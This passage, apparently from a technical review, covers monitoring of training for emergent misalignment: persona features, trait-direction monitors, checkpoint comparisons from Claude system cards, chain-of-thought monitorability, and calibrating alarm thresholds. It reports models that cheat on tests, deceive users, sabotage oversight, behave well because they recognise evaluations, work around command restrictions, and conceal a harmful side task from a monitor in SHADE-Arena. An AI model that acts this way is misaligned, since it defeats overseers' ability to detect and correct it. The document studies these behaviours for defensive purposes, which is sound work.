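However, "earlier" here means at a lower share of bad data, not at an earlier training step. Each mixture produced a separate, finished model, so the model trained on 5 per cent bad data is not a checkpoint of the one trained on 75 per cent. The 5 per cent model also finished training with a score of zero, so the alarm was false if it was meant to predict broad misbehaviour in that run. The result is better evidence that the feature can detect bad training data, a use that Wang and colleagues also suggest.

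A simple behavioural test may give a similar warning. When Wang and colleagues varied the share of insecure code, a test of how often the model wrote vulnerable code rose above its usual level before the broader tests did. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) suggests why such narrow tests are useful. It finds that the rate of a trait inside the training domain often has a regular relationship with the rate outside it:

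Φ⁻¹(rate outside) = a + b × Φ⁻¹(rate inside)

Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. With a = −1.5 and b = 1, a model that misbehaves on 16 per cent of prompts inside the training domain does so on only 0.6 per cent outside it. At 84 per cent inside, the rate outside is about 31 per cent. Someone who tests the training domain would therefore see the problem long before it became obvious elsewhere. The slope b varies, and it was steeper for unsafe traits when fine-tuning changed only the earlier layers.

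The toxic persona feature was also chosen by researchers who already knew the outcome. Wang and colleagues ranked the features using questions known to reveal the misbehaviour, then used the misbehaviour itself to select among them. They partly tested doing without this knowledge by ranking the features on 100 examples from each fine-tuning set instead. The toxic persona feature ranked 58th, and three features related to sarcasm ranked 45th, 47th and 73rd, so an engineer who read through the top 100 might have noticed them. But two of the ten selected features fell outside the top 1,000, and the ranking was still averaged over nine runs that the researchers knew had gone wrong.

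Two further experiments indicate how well the feature generalises. GPT-4o models fine-tuned to cheat on coding tests scored zero for misalignment, but the feature was more active in them than in models trained on honest solutions. These models had also become more likely to deceive users and sabotage oversight, so the feature detected a change that the main behavioural test missed. Fine-tuning on human-written data, by contrast, sometimes produced malicious answers within 5 to 10 steps while the feature was barely active. Those answers came with a loss of coherence, and Wang and colleagues think they had a different cause.

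Similar features exist in other models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) compared four open-weight models before and after misalignment training. Features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation strengthened, while those related to safety and the assistant's identity weakened. Steering single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62 per cent in aligned models. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that a feature for the normal assistant persona had the largest drop in activation in misaligned models compared with controls, which a monitor tracking only increases would miss.

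### Trait directions tracked through fine-tuning

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced persona vectors, which are directions for traits such as "evil" or sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). A second model scores each of the model's answers from 0 to 100 for coherence and for the intended trait, and researchers discard those that fall short. They then compute the vectors with the same subtraction, averaging the activations over the tokens of the remaining answers.

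*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that training data that shifted Qwen2.5-14B further along the vector representing "evil" also led to stronger expression of that trait. Examples written in an evil character shifted the model further than incorrect health advice did. But the shift was measured by comparing the base model with the fine-tuned one, so the result doesn't show whether the internal change came before the change in behavior.

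In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) report detailed timing for their trait monitor, which had a lead time close to zero. Before fine-tuning, they built directions for seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (acceptance of correction), sycophancy and confidence. Every ten training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and recorded how far the average activation had moved along each direction. They then used a random forest to predict the misalignment rate from the seven movements, with an alarm set to go off when the prediction exceeded 6 per cent.

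Nghiem and colleagues trained the random forest on 48 runs on four data sets, including insecure code and bad medical advice. They tested it on 36 runs on three other data sets, using four models with seven to nine billion weights. Of the 468 checkpoints in the test, 217 were dangerous, meaning that more than 6 per cent of their answers were misaligned. The table compares the monitor with other signals, in per cent.

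| Signal | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms at safe checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| One "evil" persona vector | 3.7 | 25.5 |
| Size of weight changes, by layer | 17.1 | 10.8 |
| Total movement of activations | 24.0 | 2.0 |
| SAE with 256 features | 31.8 | 19.9 |
| Training loss | 47.0 | 15.9 |

The choice of traits clearly mattered. The monitor missed 36.9 per cent of the dangerous checkpoints when it used seven directions for harmless qualities such as humour and formality, and 43.9 per cent when it used random directions. The comparison is less informative about SAEs, because the one tested was tiny compared with OpenAI's. The prediction method also mattered a lot. With the same seven traits, gradient boosting, another method based on decision trees, gave 11.6 per cent false alarms, while a linear method gave 21.1 per cent false alarms and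 missed 16.6 per cent of the dangerous checkpoints.

In the 24 runs that became dangerous, the alarm came before the behavioural threshold four times, at the same checkpoint 16 times and after it four times. The median lead time was zero and the mean was 0.4 steps. The longest average lead was 10 steps, equal to the spacing between checkpoints, for Llama 3.1 8B on risky financial advice.

The lead times were short partly because Nghiem and colleagues trained the random forest to predict the misalignment rate at the current checkpoint. An ideal version would therefore sound the alarm only when the behaviour crossed the threshold. All five of its false alarms came in runs that later became dangerous, so they were early warnings, although the table counts them as errors. A monitor trained to predict the rate 20 or 30 steps ahead might do better, although it could also raise more alarms in runs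 that stay safe.

The date of the behavioural change is uncertain too. Each checkpoint was tested once on each of 72 questions, so if every answer could be scored, five misaligned answers were enough to cross the 6 per cent threshold. A model with a true rate of 5 per cent would cross it by chance about 29 per cent of the time. In a single run, a one-checkpoint gap between the alarm and the behavioural change therefore means little.

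Nghiem and colleagues present the monitor as a low-compute way to decide when to run a full behavioural test. A matched experiment supports this use. They fine-tuned each model on dangerous answers about extreme sports and, separately, on harmless answers to the same questions. In the Llama model, harmless training moved the activations 72 per cent as far as dangerous training did, so a monitor of total movement could easily have failed to distinguish the two. The trait-based monitor raised false alarms at only 0.9 per cent of safe checkpoints and missed 6.2 per cent of dangerous ones.

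The directions were fixed in advance, but the alarm still depended on examples of the misbehaviour. In one test, Nghiem and colleagues removed all the data sets of harmful advice from the calibration runs, along with the one other data set that had made every model dangerous. The monitor then missed 68 per cent of the dangerous checkpoints. It also transferred unevenly to other conditions:

- When fine-tuning updated all the weights instead of using LoRA, it missed about 22 per cent.
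- On Qwen 2.5 14B, it missed all of them until the researchers recalibrated it on that model, after which it missed 16.4 per cent.
- In models that were already misaligned at the start, it did not work reliably even after recalibration.

Other experiments cast doubt on tracking any single direction. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, found a direction in Qwen2.5-32B that causes broad misalignment, but whether fine-tuning uses it depends on the method. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that in Drake and Eberstadt's insecure-code experiments, LoRA moved the model along this direction, while full fine-tuning on identical data did not. The model's movement matched the direction less closely as LoRA's capacity grew, and the sign of the match reversed under full fine-tuning. Nghiem and colleagues,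 however, found that the two methods moved their smaller models in nearly the same way in all the dangerous test runs, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.91. The studies used different models and data, so it is unclear which result is more typical.

### Matching features between checkpoints

As with attributions, the starting model is a sensible reference for fine-tuning but not for pretraining, which begins with random weights. A direction that represents a trait at the end of pretraining may represent nothing at the beginning. A monitor that keeps one direction fixed may miss a trait that the model encodes in another way. If researchers build a new direction at every checkpoint, they need to know whether the old and new directions represent the same thing.

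In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) rebuilt persona vectors for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) at 17 pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B. The first usable vectors appeared after about 0.22 per cent of the training and had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 to the final vectors. Similarity to the final vectors rose steadily at later checkpoints, and most of the change between neighbouring checkpoints came early.

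A similarity of 0.3 is low but far above chance, since two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 1/√4096 ≈ 0.016. Adding the early vectors to the activations of the fully trained chat model also still increased the corresponding trait. But a monitor based on an early vector would be rather insensitive later in training. If the model moved by 1 along the final direction, the monitor would register a movement of only 0.3.

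The steering test is useful for matching directions because it compares their effects as well as their angles. But it can't show when a trait first formed. The method requires coherent text that expresses the trait, so Moskvoretskii and colleagues describe their dates as conservative. The strength of a vector's effect also didn't track how often the model successfully expressed the trait when asked. Finding a vector early therefore shows that the model can represent an evil character, not that it tends to behave like one.

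SAE features are harder to match. Two SAEs trained separately at two checkpoints number their features differently, and one may divide a concept that the other treats as a single feature. A crosscoder avoids this by learning one set of features for all the checkpoints together. Each checkpoint keeps its own direction for each feature, as *Crosscoding Through Time* explains, and the lengths of these directions indicate where the feature matters. For two checkpoints, a common measure is

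relative norm = ‖d₂‖ / (‖d₁‖ + ‖d₂‖)

The second checkpoint's fraction of the combined length is about 0.5 if both checkpoints have the feature, near 0 if only the first has it, and near 1 if only the second does. For example, lengths of 0.2 in the first checkpoint and 1.8 in the second give 0.9, so the feature belongs mostly to the second.

A crosscoder is better suited to studying finished training runs than to live monitoring, because it needs the activations of every checkpoint before it can learn the shared features. A live monitor would have to retrain it as new checkpoints arrived, which could change the features. A single fixed sparse autoencoder (SAE) is more practical, but it can describe new activations only with the features it already has. If training creates a concept that the SAE lacks, the concept may appear as reconstruction error or as a mixture of unrelated features.

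### Comparing checkpoints of Claude

For Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), researchers compared an early snapshot from post-training (the stage after pretraining) with the final model. They trained an SAE on one snapshot and checked that it reconstructed the activations of other snapshots equally well. They then looked for the features whose activation had increased most on several sets of prompts, including "honeypots", invented scenarios that tempt the model to do something harmful.

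Features for fake or fictional content were among the ten that rose most on the misalignment tests. A feature for fake or suspicious content rose most on the honeypots, where the researchers measured activations only on the prompts, so its rise could not simply reflect the model's own remarks that the scenario was a test. Features for mystical or harmful AI characters weakened, which Anthropic interprets as a sign of real improvement.

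The final model explicitly recognised the honeypots as tests over 80 per cent of the time and misbehaved in none of 100 cases. To see whether recognition was part of the reason, the researchers steered the model away from features and directions connected with it. Misbehaviour rose to as much as 8 or 9 per cent, but stayed at zero when they steered with ten random features instead. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11 per cent of cases without steering. Anthropic concludes that the good behaviour partly depended on the model recognising the tests, but that training had also improved the model's behaviour in other ways.

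Misbehaviour on the tests had fallen during training, and the scores alone would have suggested a straightforward improvement, but the internal comparison gave a reason to doubt part of it. The comparison was not an early warning, since it used only two snapshots and the model's explicit remarks about being tested had also increased. The ranking did not depend on the outcome, but people picked the relevant features from a mixed list. On ordinary chat prompts, the features that rose most concerned conversation formatting.

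The features also predicted individual answers poorly. In 1,000 responses from the earlier snapshot, they only weakly distinguished good from bad behaviour among answers that did not mention a test. Heat maps of medical images had the same weakness.

The researchers also compared snapshots without looking inside them, by exaggerating the difference between their outputs:

amplified score = new score + α × (new score − old score)

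If training raises a token's score from 1 to 2, an amplification factor α of 1 raises it further to 3. This makes rare new behaviours more common and so easier to find. With Sonnet 4 as the old model, the amplified model recognised tests more often and sometimes earlier in its answer. It was also blunter with users who were wrong, perhaps because training had reduced sycophancy. The method needs no SAE or list of features, so it is a natural alternative to internal monitoring.

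In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports using SAE features and other interpretability methods in its alignment assessment. Its April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview describes monitoring during training. Anthropic chose SAE features for a preset list of concepts, such as deception, reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the way training scores a task) and evaluation awareness, and later added features it noticed in individual cases. It sampled transcripts from reinforcement learning, the stage in which the model attempts tasks and receives rewards. It flagged a transcript if a feature's highest activation reached the 99th percentile of a comparison set. Another model sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and removed uninteresting ones, such as those where Claude was only reading about deception. People then reviewed the most worrying groups.

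The sorting matters because the threshold alone is bound to flag many ordinary transcripts. If 20 independent features each flag 1 per cent of ordinary transcripts, about 18 per cent will have at least one flag. Longer transcripts also tend to have higher maximum activations, so they are probably more likely to cross the threshold.

In one flagged case, a feature for strategic manipulation became active while the model searched the file system for the criteria for grading its work. In another, features for stealthy investigation and bypassing security were active while the model worked around restrictions on running commands. The transcripts already showed this behaviour, so the features helped people find misbehaviour rather than predict it, but they did so early enough to affect training. Anthropic says it sometimes corrected problems found this way but never used the features directly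 as a training signal.

Anthropic also used attribution in these investigations, but attributed outputs to features instead of input tokens. This can show which features influence an answer, but their influence was not always in the expected direction. Features that represent a rule violation made the violation more likely in some contexts and less likely in others, perhaps because they also prompted caution. A rise in such a feature is therefore not a clear sign that violations are becoming more likely. Although some destructive behaviours became more common during post-training, Anthropic had difficulty tracing the changes to general internal mechanisms.

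Behavioural measurements of evaluation awareness can also be ambiguous. According to the commentary *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, Anthropic observed more explicit awareness in Opus 4.8 than in recent models, while results from Petri, an automated testing tool, suggested less. When two measures of behaviour disagree, it is hard to tell when the behaviour changed, and therefore whether an internal signal came first.

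### Written reasoning as a second kind of explanation

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Engineers can read this explanation at every checkpoint without access to the model's activations. It is useful for monitoring only if it reflects how the model reaches its answer, and training can change whether it does.

A model's reasoning sometimes reveals emergent misalignment directly. Wang and colleagues trained versions of OpenAI's o3-mini with reinforcement learning that rewarded incorrect advice. In their reasoning, these models referred to a character other than ChatGPT, such as a "bad boy" persona, on substantially more prompts than models rewarded for correct advice. The comparison used checkpoints at which the models already misbehaved, so it doesn't show whether the references appeared before the misbehavior.

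A model's reasoning can also omit shortcuts the model used to reach its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) calls reasoning faithful if the information that determines the answer passes from the prompt through the reasoning to the answer, and does not bypass the reasoning. In its experiments, standard reinforcement learning could increase a model's reward while the reasoning failed to mention many of the shortcuts the model used. Monitoring only the reasoning would then show steady progress and no sign of the unmentioned shortcuts.

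Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on SHADE-Arena, an evaluation in which a model is told to complete a main task and a harmful side task without making a monitoring model suspicious. When the monitor could read the reasoning, Mythos Preview succeeded in roughly 4 to 5 per cent of cases, compared with 0 to 3 per cent for Opus 4.6 and under 1 per cent for Sonnet 4.6. With a large reasoning budget, the two older models mentioned the side task in nearly every attempt, which gave them away, while Mythos Preview's reasoning stayed on the main task. When the monitor could not see the reasoning, Mythos Preview had only a modest advantage over the older models.

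The newer model's written reasoning was less informative to the monitor in this test, though in most cases it still revealed the side task or the model failed for other reasons. The models were already fully trained and had been told to hide the side task, so the results don't show when in training the difference arose, or how informative the reasoning is when nobody asks the model to conceal anything.

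In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar and Bakker (2026) list several kinds of training that can weaken the link between a model's reasoning and its behaviour, including training it to reason more briefly. In general, training on a signal used for monitoring can make it less informative. To restore the link, they trained models to increase the mutual information between reasoning and output, which is how much reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output. If a model answers yes or no with equal probability, reasoning that always reveals the answer provides one bit of information, and reasoning unrelated to the answer provides none.

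This training recovered most or all of the loss in three models whose reasoning had become less useful to a monitor. Reasoning can have high mutual information without being faithful, because reasoning that ends by stating the answer has the full one bit even if the reasons before it are invented. However, Anwar and Bakker found that the improvements went together with more faithful reasoning and also helped monitors that read activations to predict unsafe behaviour.

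## What would a monitor need before its alarms could be trusted?

An alarm can be trusted if ordinary training rarely sets it off and harmful changes usually do. The studies that tracked attributions during training did not test this, so most of the evidence below comes from retrained models, tests of explainers and one study of internal measurements.

### A noise floor

Engineers estimate the noise floor by training several ordinary models that differ only in the random seed and generating explanations for each model on the same probe inputs. The seed determines the order of the examples, the starting weights of any new layers, and which units the training program switches off at random.

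*Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics*, by Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert, shows how much these chance differences can matter. They trained CamemBERT, a French language model, with 200 seeds to tell news reports from opinion pieces. They kept the 100 most accurate models, among which the best and worst did not differ significantly, and explained only texts that all 100 classified the same way. The LRP word scores still differed between models. In one 51-word text, the 100 models' seven highest-scoring words included only ten different words in total when training had changed only the final classification layers, but most of the text when training had updated all the weights. Part of this variation may be harmless, because LRP scores can change when a network encodes the same function differently.

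To measure the variation, Bogaert and colleagues compute a mean explanation from 90 of the models and correlate each of the other ten with it, repeating this until every model has been left out once. They convert each correlation ρ to F = arctanh(ρ), which makes the values roughly normal, and report the average as F̄ ± 2σ/√m for m models, converted back to a correlation. Suppose F̄ is 0.8 and σ is 0.3. With 100 models, the average correlation lies between about 0.63 and 0.70, but with ten the range is 0.54 to 0.76, so ten runs give only a rough estimate of the noise floor.

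A mean explanation can also misrepresent the runs it comes from. In *EvoXplain*, Bensmail (2026) trained a small network 200 times on each of five splits of a census data set to predict whether a person earns over $50,000. For each network, Bensmail averaged the SHAP scores of people near the decision boundary, then grouped the networks by these averages. In every split they fell into two groups, although accuracy was always about 85.3 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.1 to 0.2 points. The score for capital gains was strongly negative in one group and weakly negative in the other. Networks trained on breast cancer data formed a single group. When there are two groups, the mean explanation may lie between them and resemble that of no actual network, so a monitor that used it as a reference could flag every ordinary run as unusual.

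The evidence for two separate groups is not conclusive. Bensmail accepts a grouping if its silhouette score, which measures how much closer networks are to their own group than to the other, is high enough. The scores for the census data were between 0.41 and 0.57. But points spread evenly along a line score about 0.6 when split in the middle, so the networks may vary continuously. In either case, engineers need to know the whole spread of ordinary runs, not just the average.

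The probe inputs must be the same in all these runs. Caraker and colleagues compared 50 models trained with different seeds and found that 23 per cent of feature pairs had an unstable order on a fixed test set. When each seed had its own test set, the figure was 37 per cent. A noise floor measured on changing inputs would therefore be too high, and the monitor would miss real changes.

Coarser summaries of explanations can be more stable across training seeds. In *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026), neural networks that plan delivery routes were trained with different seeds and agreed on the most important stop only about half the time. They agreed on the most important family of features 95 to 99 per cent of the time for one architecture, but only about 63 per cent for some others. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) reports that individual heat maps can vary across seeds,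 but correlations between the scores of image regions stay stable when computed over a whole data set. A monitor for a text model could likewise track groups of words, such as names or negations.

An average can stay steady even when many of the features behind it change. *When can an interpretability claim be trusted?* (2026) compares sets of internal features learned with three different seeds. The average quality of the match differed by no more than 0.0054 between seeds, yet by a strict standard, 55 per cent of the 384 target features appeared in at least one set but not in all three.

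These studies mostly compare separate models, which can differ much more than neighbouring checkpoints of one run. To set an alarm for drift between steps 900 and 975, engineers need to know how much ordinary runs drift between those steps.

### How far have the weights moved?

Drift also depends on the size of the training steps. Meyer, Ley and colleagues, in *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations* (2023), prove that the average change in a model's gradients between weights θ₁ and θ₂ obeys

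average of ‖∇f(x; θ₁) − ∇f(x; θ₂)‖ ≤ L × ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖

Here L measures how sensitive the gradients are to the weights along the straight line from θ₁ to θ₂. A small change in the weights can change gradient explanations only slightly, unless L is very large.

A falling learning rate lowers drift per epoch by itself. Many training programs reduce the rate steadily to zero. Over five epochs, the average rate in each epoch is then 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 times the starting value. Suppose the weights move in proportion to the rate, and explanations change by 0.1 per unit of movement throughout. Drift falls from 0.09 in the first epoch to 0.01 in the fifth, so the explanations appear to have settled. Dividing drift by the distance the weights moved corrects this, giving 0.1 in every epoch. It can also reveal a change that the raw drift hides. A drift of 0.06 in the fourth epoch is lower than the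 first epoch's 0.09, but 0.06/0.3 = 0.2, which is twice the usual value.

The usual value holds for only one way of training. Meyer and colleagues fine-tuned small networks on slightly changed life expectancy data, using three strengths of weight decay. The last column divides the networks' average gradient change by the distance.

| Weight decay | Distance moved by the weights | Change in gradients | Change per unit of distance |
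|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.69 | 0.201 | 0.119 |
| 0.001 | 1.53 | 0.122 | 0.080 |
| 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.010 | 0.011 |

The strongest weight decay cut the distance by 44 per cent and the change in gradients by 95 per cent. Weight decay may have made the gradients themselves smaller, which would explain part of the larger drop. Replacing ReLUs with a smoother function, which lowers the model's curvature, also reduced both. Each explainer needs its own noise floor, because some explanations change more than others after retraining. When models were retrained on noisy loan data, the old and new models agreed on 55 per cent of the top five features and their signs with plain gradients, and on 94 per cent with SmoothGrad.

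Distance is also an imperfect measure, because rescaling a hidden unit can move the weights a long way without changing the function, which makes the ratio misleadingly small. It is safest to compare against ordinary runs at the same step and with the same learning rate schedule, and to plot the distance alongside to help explain any difference.

### Controls

A monitor is useless if its explanations hardly depend on the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* tests this by replacing a network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and comparing the heat maps before and after. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, but those from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at each ReLU, stayed almost the same even when the whole network was random. They resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. The paper also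 compares a normal network's explanations with those of a network trained on shuffled labels until it had memorised over 95 per cent of them.

Later work has shown that the randomisation test can't rank explainers. It gives noisy explanations better scores, and it assumes that randomising the upper layers produces a completely different function, which Binder and colleagues show is false. If the lower layers ignore a patch of grass, no upper layer can respond to it, so a faithful explainer must give that patch a score of zero both before and after the upper layers are randomised. In a ResNet-34, connections that skip layers carry activations past the randomised part, and the class scores remained clearly correlated with the original ones. LRP and guided backpropagation did worse than gradient methods on the randomisation test but better at identifying the regions that affected the output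 when blurred. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that results also depend on the task, and that guided backpropagation passes on some specially designed tasks. For a monitor, the test works best as a minimum requirement that rules out any explainer whose scores stay much the same when the whole network is randomised.

Engineers should also explain the same checkpoint twice. Any difference between the two explanations comes from the explainer, for example because it samples random inputs. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) reports that SHAP gave almost identical scores every time on two data sets, but that on another, five repetitions were too few for a reliable estimate with some explainers. Training twice with the same seed shows how much variation the hardware and software add.

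A monitor can give identical results when queried repeatedly today and still give results next month that aren't comparable. Chlenski and colleagues queried a hosted Gemini model five times and got identical outputs, but those outputs had a correlation of only 0.925 with a run from an earlier date, because the hosted models had changed in between. Engineers can guard against this by explaining an old checkpoint again after every software update.

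A monitor also needs to be tested on runs with a deliberately planted change, to show that it can detect one, and on runs where the change can't happen, to show that it doesn't raise false alarms. The best example uses an internal measurement rather than attributions. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 45 small transformers on an artificial language. Thirty could learn to continue repeated sequences (induction). The other 15 couldn't, because ten had training data without repetition and five had only one layer. The alarm went off when one of the network's attention heads, which move information between tokens, began to focus on the previous token. The alarm preceded the ability in all 30 models that could learn it and never went off in the other 15.

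Howe then designed a language in which the previous token was useful in itself, and the alarm went off in all ten runs that could never learn induction. Requiring an early sign of the behaviour to appear at the same time removed these false alarms. An attribution monitor needs a similar test, such as a new token that appears often but is unrelated to the label. If this token sets off the alarm, the monitor is detecting new text rather than a shortcut.

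A second explainer is a further control, but only if it is really different. Koenen and Wright argue that explainers often disagree because they answer different questions, and they divide them into four groups:

- Plain gradients and SmoothGrad measure how sensitive the output is to each input.
- Gradient×input and LRP measure contributions relative to a fixed reference, usually zero.
- Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT measure contributions relative to a reference that the user chooses.
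- Shapley-based methods compare the output with its average over many inputs.

For a term 2x in a model, the gradient is always 2, while gradient×input is 2 at x = 1 and 6 at x = 3. This difference isn't evidence about the quality of either method, so engineers should check whether each method's scores are drifting unusually for that method, rather than whether the two methods give the same scores. In ReLU networks without constant terms, gradient×input and a common form of DeepLIFT with a zero baseline always give identical scores, so agreement between them adds no evidence. Comparing gradient×input with occlusion is more informative.

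### Probe inputs on which the cues disagree

If two cues always occur together in the probe set, the outputs can't show which one the model uses. In the earlier model w·x₁ + (1 − w)·x₂, the input (1, −1) separates the cues. The output there is 2w − 1, so it shows both that w has changed and that the change matters. For the cow classifier, the probe set should contain cows on grass, cows on beaches, and grass without cows.

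Random sampling often misses inputs on which the cues disagree. If these make up 0.5 per cent of cases, a random set of 200 probes has a 37 per cent chance of containing none. Engineers therefore have to add them deliberately and compute their drift separately, so that the average over ordinary inputs doesn't hide it. If no natural examples exist, engineers can edit other inputs to make the cues disagree. They should then also include edited inputs on which the cues still agree, to check that the model isn't reacting to the editing.

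This covers only cues someone has thought of. To catch others, the probe set should include some of the training data, which will contain any common shortcut, unlike Dhayalkar's validation sentences.

### Setting the threshold

A monitor checks for drift many times, so a small false-alarm rate per checkpoint adds up. With 200 independent checkpoints and a rate of 1 per cent, engineers should expect two false alarms per run, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87 per cent. A rate of 1 in 10,000 reduces this chance to 2 per cent. But calibrating the threshold for that rate takes about 10,000 ordinary checkpoints, or 50 complete control runs, because only one false alarm would occur in that many checkpoints on average.

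Requiring two alarms in a row doesn't rule out false alarms caused by a single odd checkpoint. That checkpoint differs from both the one before it and the one after, so it causes two large drift values in succession. Consecutive false alarms would therefore probably occur in more than the roughly 2 per cent of runs expected if alarms were independent and had a 1 per cent false-alarm rate.

Calibrating on whole runs is simpler. The threshold is the highest drift recorded at any checkpoint in any control run. With 19 control runs, a new ordinary run's highest drift is equally likely to take any rank among the 20, so the run has a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding the threshold. This requires the new run to be like the controls, but it doesn't require checkpoints to be independent.

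Howe allows a false-alarm rate of at most 5 per cent, chooses thresholds on one set of runs and tests them on another, and requires at least five runs without the event in each set. That minimum is low, because an alarm that goes off falsely in 45 per cent of such runs would still have a 5 per cent chance of raising no false alarms in five. Even the 33 runs without a false alarm that Howe reports in total are compatible with a false-alarm rate of nearly 9 per cent.

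Thresholds can also stop working when the training method changes. In Howe's experiments with handwritten digits, the signal that best controlled false alarms typically gave 10,400 steps of warning in ordinary runs. It lost this lead time when an intervention altered the usual growth of the weights, which the signal depended on to avoid false alarms. In the language experiments, halving the learning rate made the interval between the alarm and the ability's appearance 2.3 times as long. Engineers therefore have to recalibrate the thresholds after any substantial change to the training settings.

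### Cost

Gradient×input needs one gradient pass per input, so explaining 500 probes at 200 checkpoints takes 100,000 passes. Fine-tuning on 20,000 examples for five epochs takes the same number, so monitoring such a run with gradient×input would roughly double the computation. Integrated gradients with 50 steps would take 5 million passes and multiply the computation by about 50. Occlusion on 30-word sentences would take about 3 million forward passes, although each needs less computation than a gradient pass.

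Control runs can take even more compute, since nineteen of them, each with the same monitoring, multiply the total by 20. This is acceptable for a small classifier but not for a large language model, which a company may train only once. For large models, engineers might calibrate on short fine-tuning runs, but they would have to show that the noise floor measured there also applies to the full training run.

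Engineers can save computation by running gradient×input at every checkpoint and using an explainer that takes more computation only after an alarm. This works only if they have kept the weights of the control runs, because they need them to measure the second explainer's noise floor too.

### Would a cheaper signal do?

Attributions are worth this effort only if they give an alarm earlier than signals that take less work and have the same false-alarm rate. One alternative is a challenge set, a set of labelled test inputs on which the suspected cues disagree. In the example with two cues, the attribution at (1, 1) and the output at (1, −1) both change as soon as w changes. Accuracy on the challenge set falls only when w drops below ½ and the output changes sign. Attributions can therefore give earlier warning than accuracy on the challenge set, but not earlier than the model's raw outputs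 on it. Unlike a challenge set, attributions don't require anyone to know the cues in advance.

Another competing signal is the average change in the model's output probabilities from one checkpoint to the next. It needs no labels and almost no extra computation, because the program already computes the outputs to get their gradients. If attributions change only when these probabilities do, the monitor doesn't need attributions until someone has to find the cause of a change.

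Howe's results show why such comparisons should include lead times. A rule based on the training loss predicted the order in which the 30 runs would learn induction as well as the attention signal did, with a rank correlation of 0.977 for both. But the median lead was 50 steps for the loss and 975 for the attention signal, so the loss detected the change mostly as it happened.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Early Warning Signals For Capabilities During Training*, proposes a signal that uses only the losses on individual probe examples. The idea is that a new ability affects many examples at once, so their losses should start to fluctuate together before the average loss falls. The method works as follows:

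1. Record the loss on every probe example at regular intervals.
2. Over a sliding window of recent steps, compute the covariance between the losses of each pair of examples.
3. Compute the eigenvalues of the resulting table, which measure how strongly the losses move along each of several independent patterns.
4. Track the variance of the eigenvalues, which the post calls the spectral heat capacity.

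If two examples' losses each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is r, the eigenvalues are 1 + r and 1 − r, which have a variance of r². That variance is 0 when the losses are uncorrelated and 0.81 when their correlation is 0.9.

According to the post, the signal worked without any tuning on grokking, the formation of induction, emergent misalignment and simple linear networks. These were all known transitions that the researchers could reproduce. Howe criticises the underlying preprint for reporting no lead times, false-alarm rates or comparisons with simpler signals. The learning rate is a complication here too, because if halving it halves the fluctuations in the losses, the eigenvalues fall to a quarter and their variance to a sixteenth, even if the correlations stay the same.

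The post acknowledges that the method can't detect a change in behaviour that the probe examples don't reflect, and that choosing these examples becomes harder for larger models. A reader asked how anyone could know that a set of examples about, say, scheming covers all the relevant skills, and whether gradual learning would also trigger the signal. Both questions apply equally to attribution monitors.

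### Deciding on the response in advance

Before training starts, engineers should write down how they will respond to an alarm. Otherwise they may explain away an inconvenient alarm or stop a healthy run because one heat map looks odd. The LessWrong post draws an analogy to nuclear reactor vessels, which slowly become brittle. Reactor engineers set limits in advance, and when a vessel approaches them, operators can reduce power, change the operating conditions, heat the steel to repair some of the damage, or retire the vessel. Engineers training a model can similarly save checkpoints more often, pause and test the model, or return to an earlier checkpoint and correct the data.

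Choosing checkpoints by the signal makes the signal weaker evidence. Suppose 20 checkpoints all place 30 per cent of their attribution on a shortcut, and measurement noise has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The lowest of the 20 measurements will be about 21 per cent on average. Engineers who choose that checkpoint will think they have reduced the problem by almost a third, although its true share is still 30 per cent.

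Retraining until the monitor raises no alarm is worse. If contaminated data give every model the shortcut and the monitor misses it in 20 per cent of them, the engineers have a 67 per cent chance of getting a model that raises no alarm within five attempts, even though that model also has the shortcut. Selection can still be useful when some candidates are better than others, but only evidence that wasn't used to choose the model, such as a reserved test set, can then show that it is sound.

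### A plan for a small fine-tuning run

The following plan is illustrative and untested. It assumes engineers regularly fine-tune DistilBERT to classify the sentiment of film reviews. They have 60,000 sentences that people have checked for shortcuts, and they want to train on 20,000 new ones.

| Choice | Setting |
|---|---|
| Training | 3 epochs in batches of 32, which makes 1,875 steps; learning rate falls steadily from 0.00002 to zero |
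| Checkpoints | Every 75 steps, 25 in total |
| Probe set | 400 sentences: 150 random validation sentences, 100 on which suspected cues disagree, and 150 from the run's own training data as they appear in the last epoch |
| Explained output | Positive score minus negative score |
| Explainer | Gradient×input, added up for each token with its sign, without padding |
| Drift | 1 − cosine similarity for each sentence, averaged separately for the three groups of probes |
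| References | The previous checkpoint and the one at step 300, starting at step 375 |
| Also recorded | Total size of the attributions; distance moved by the weights |
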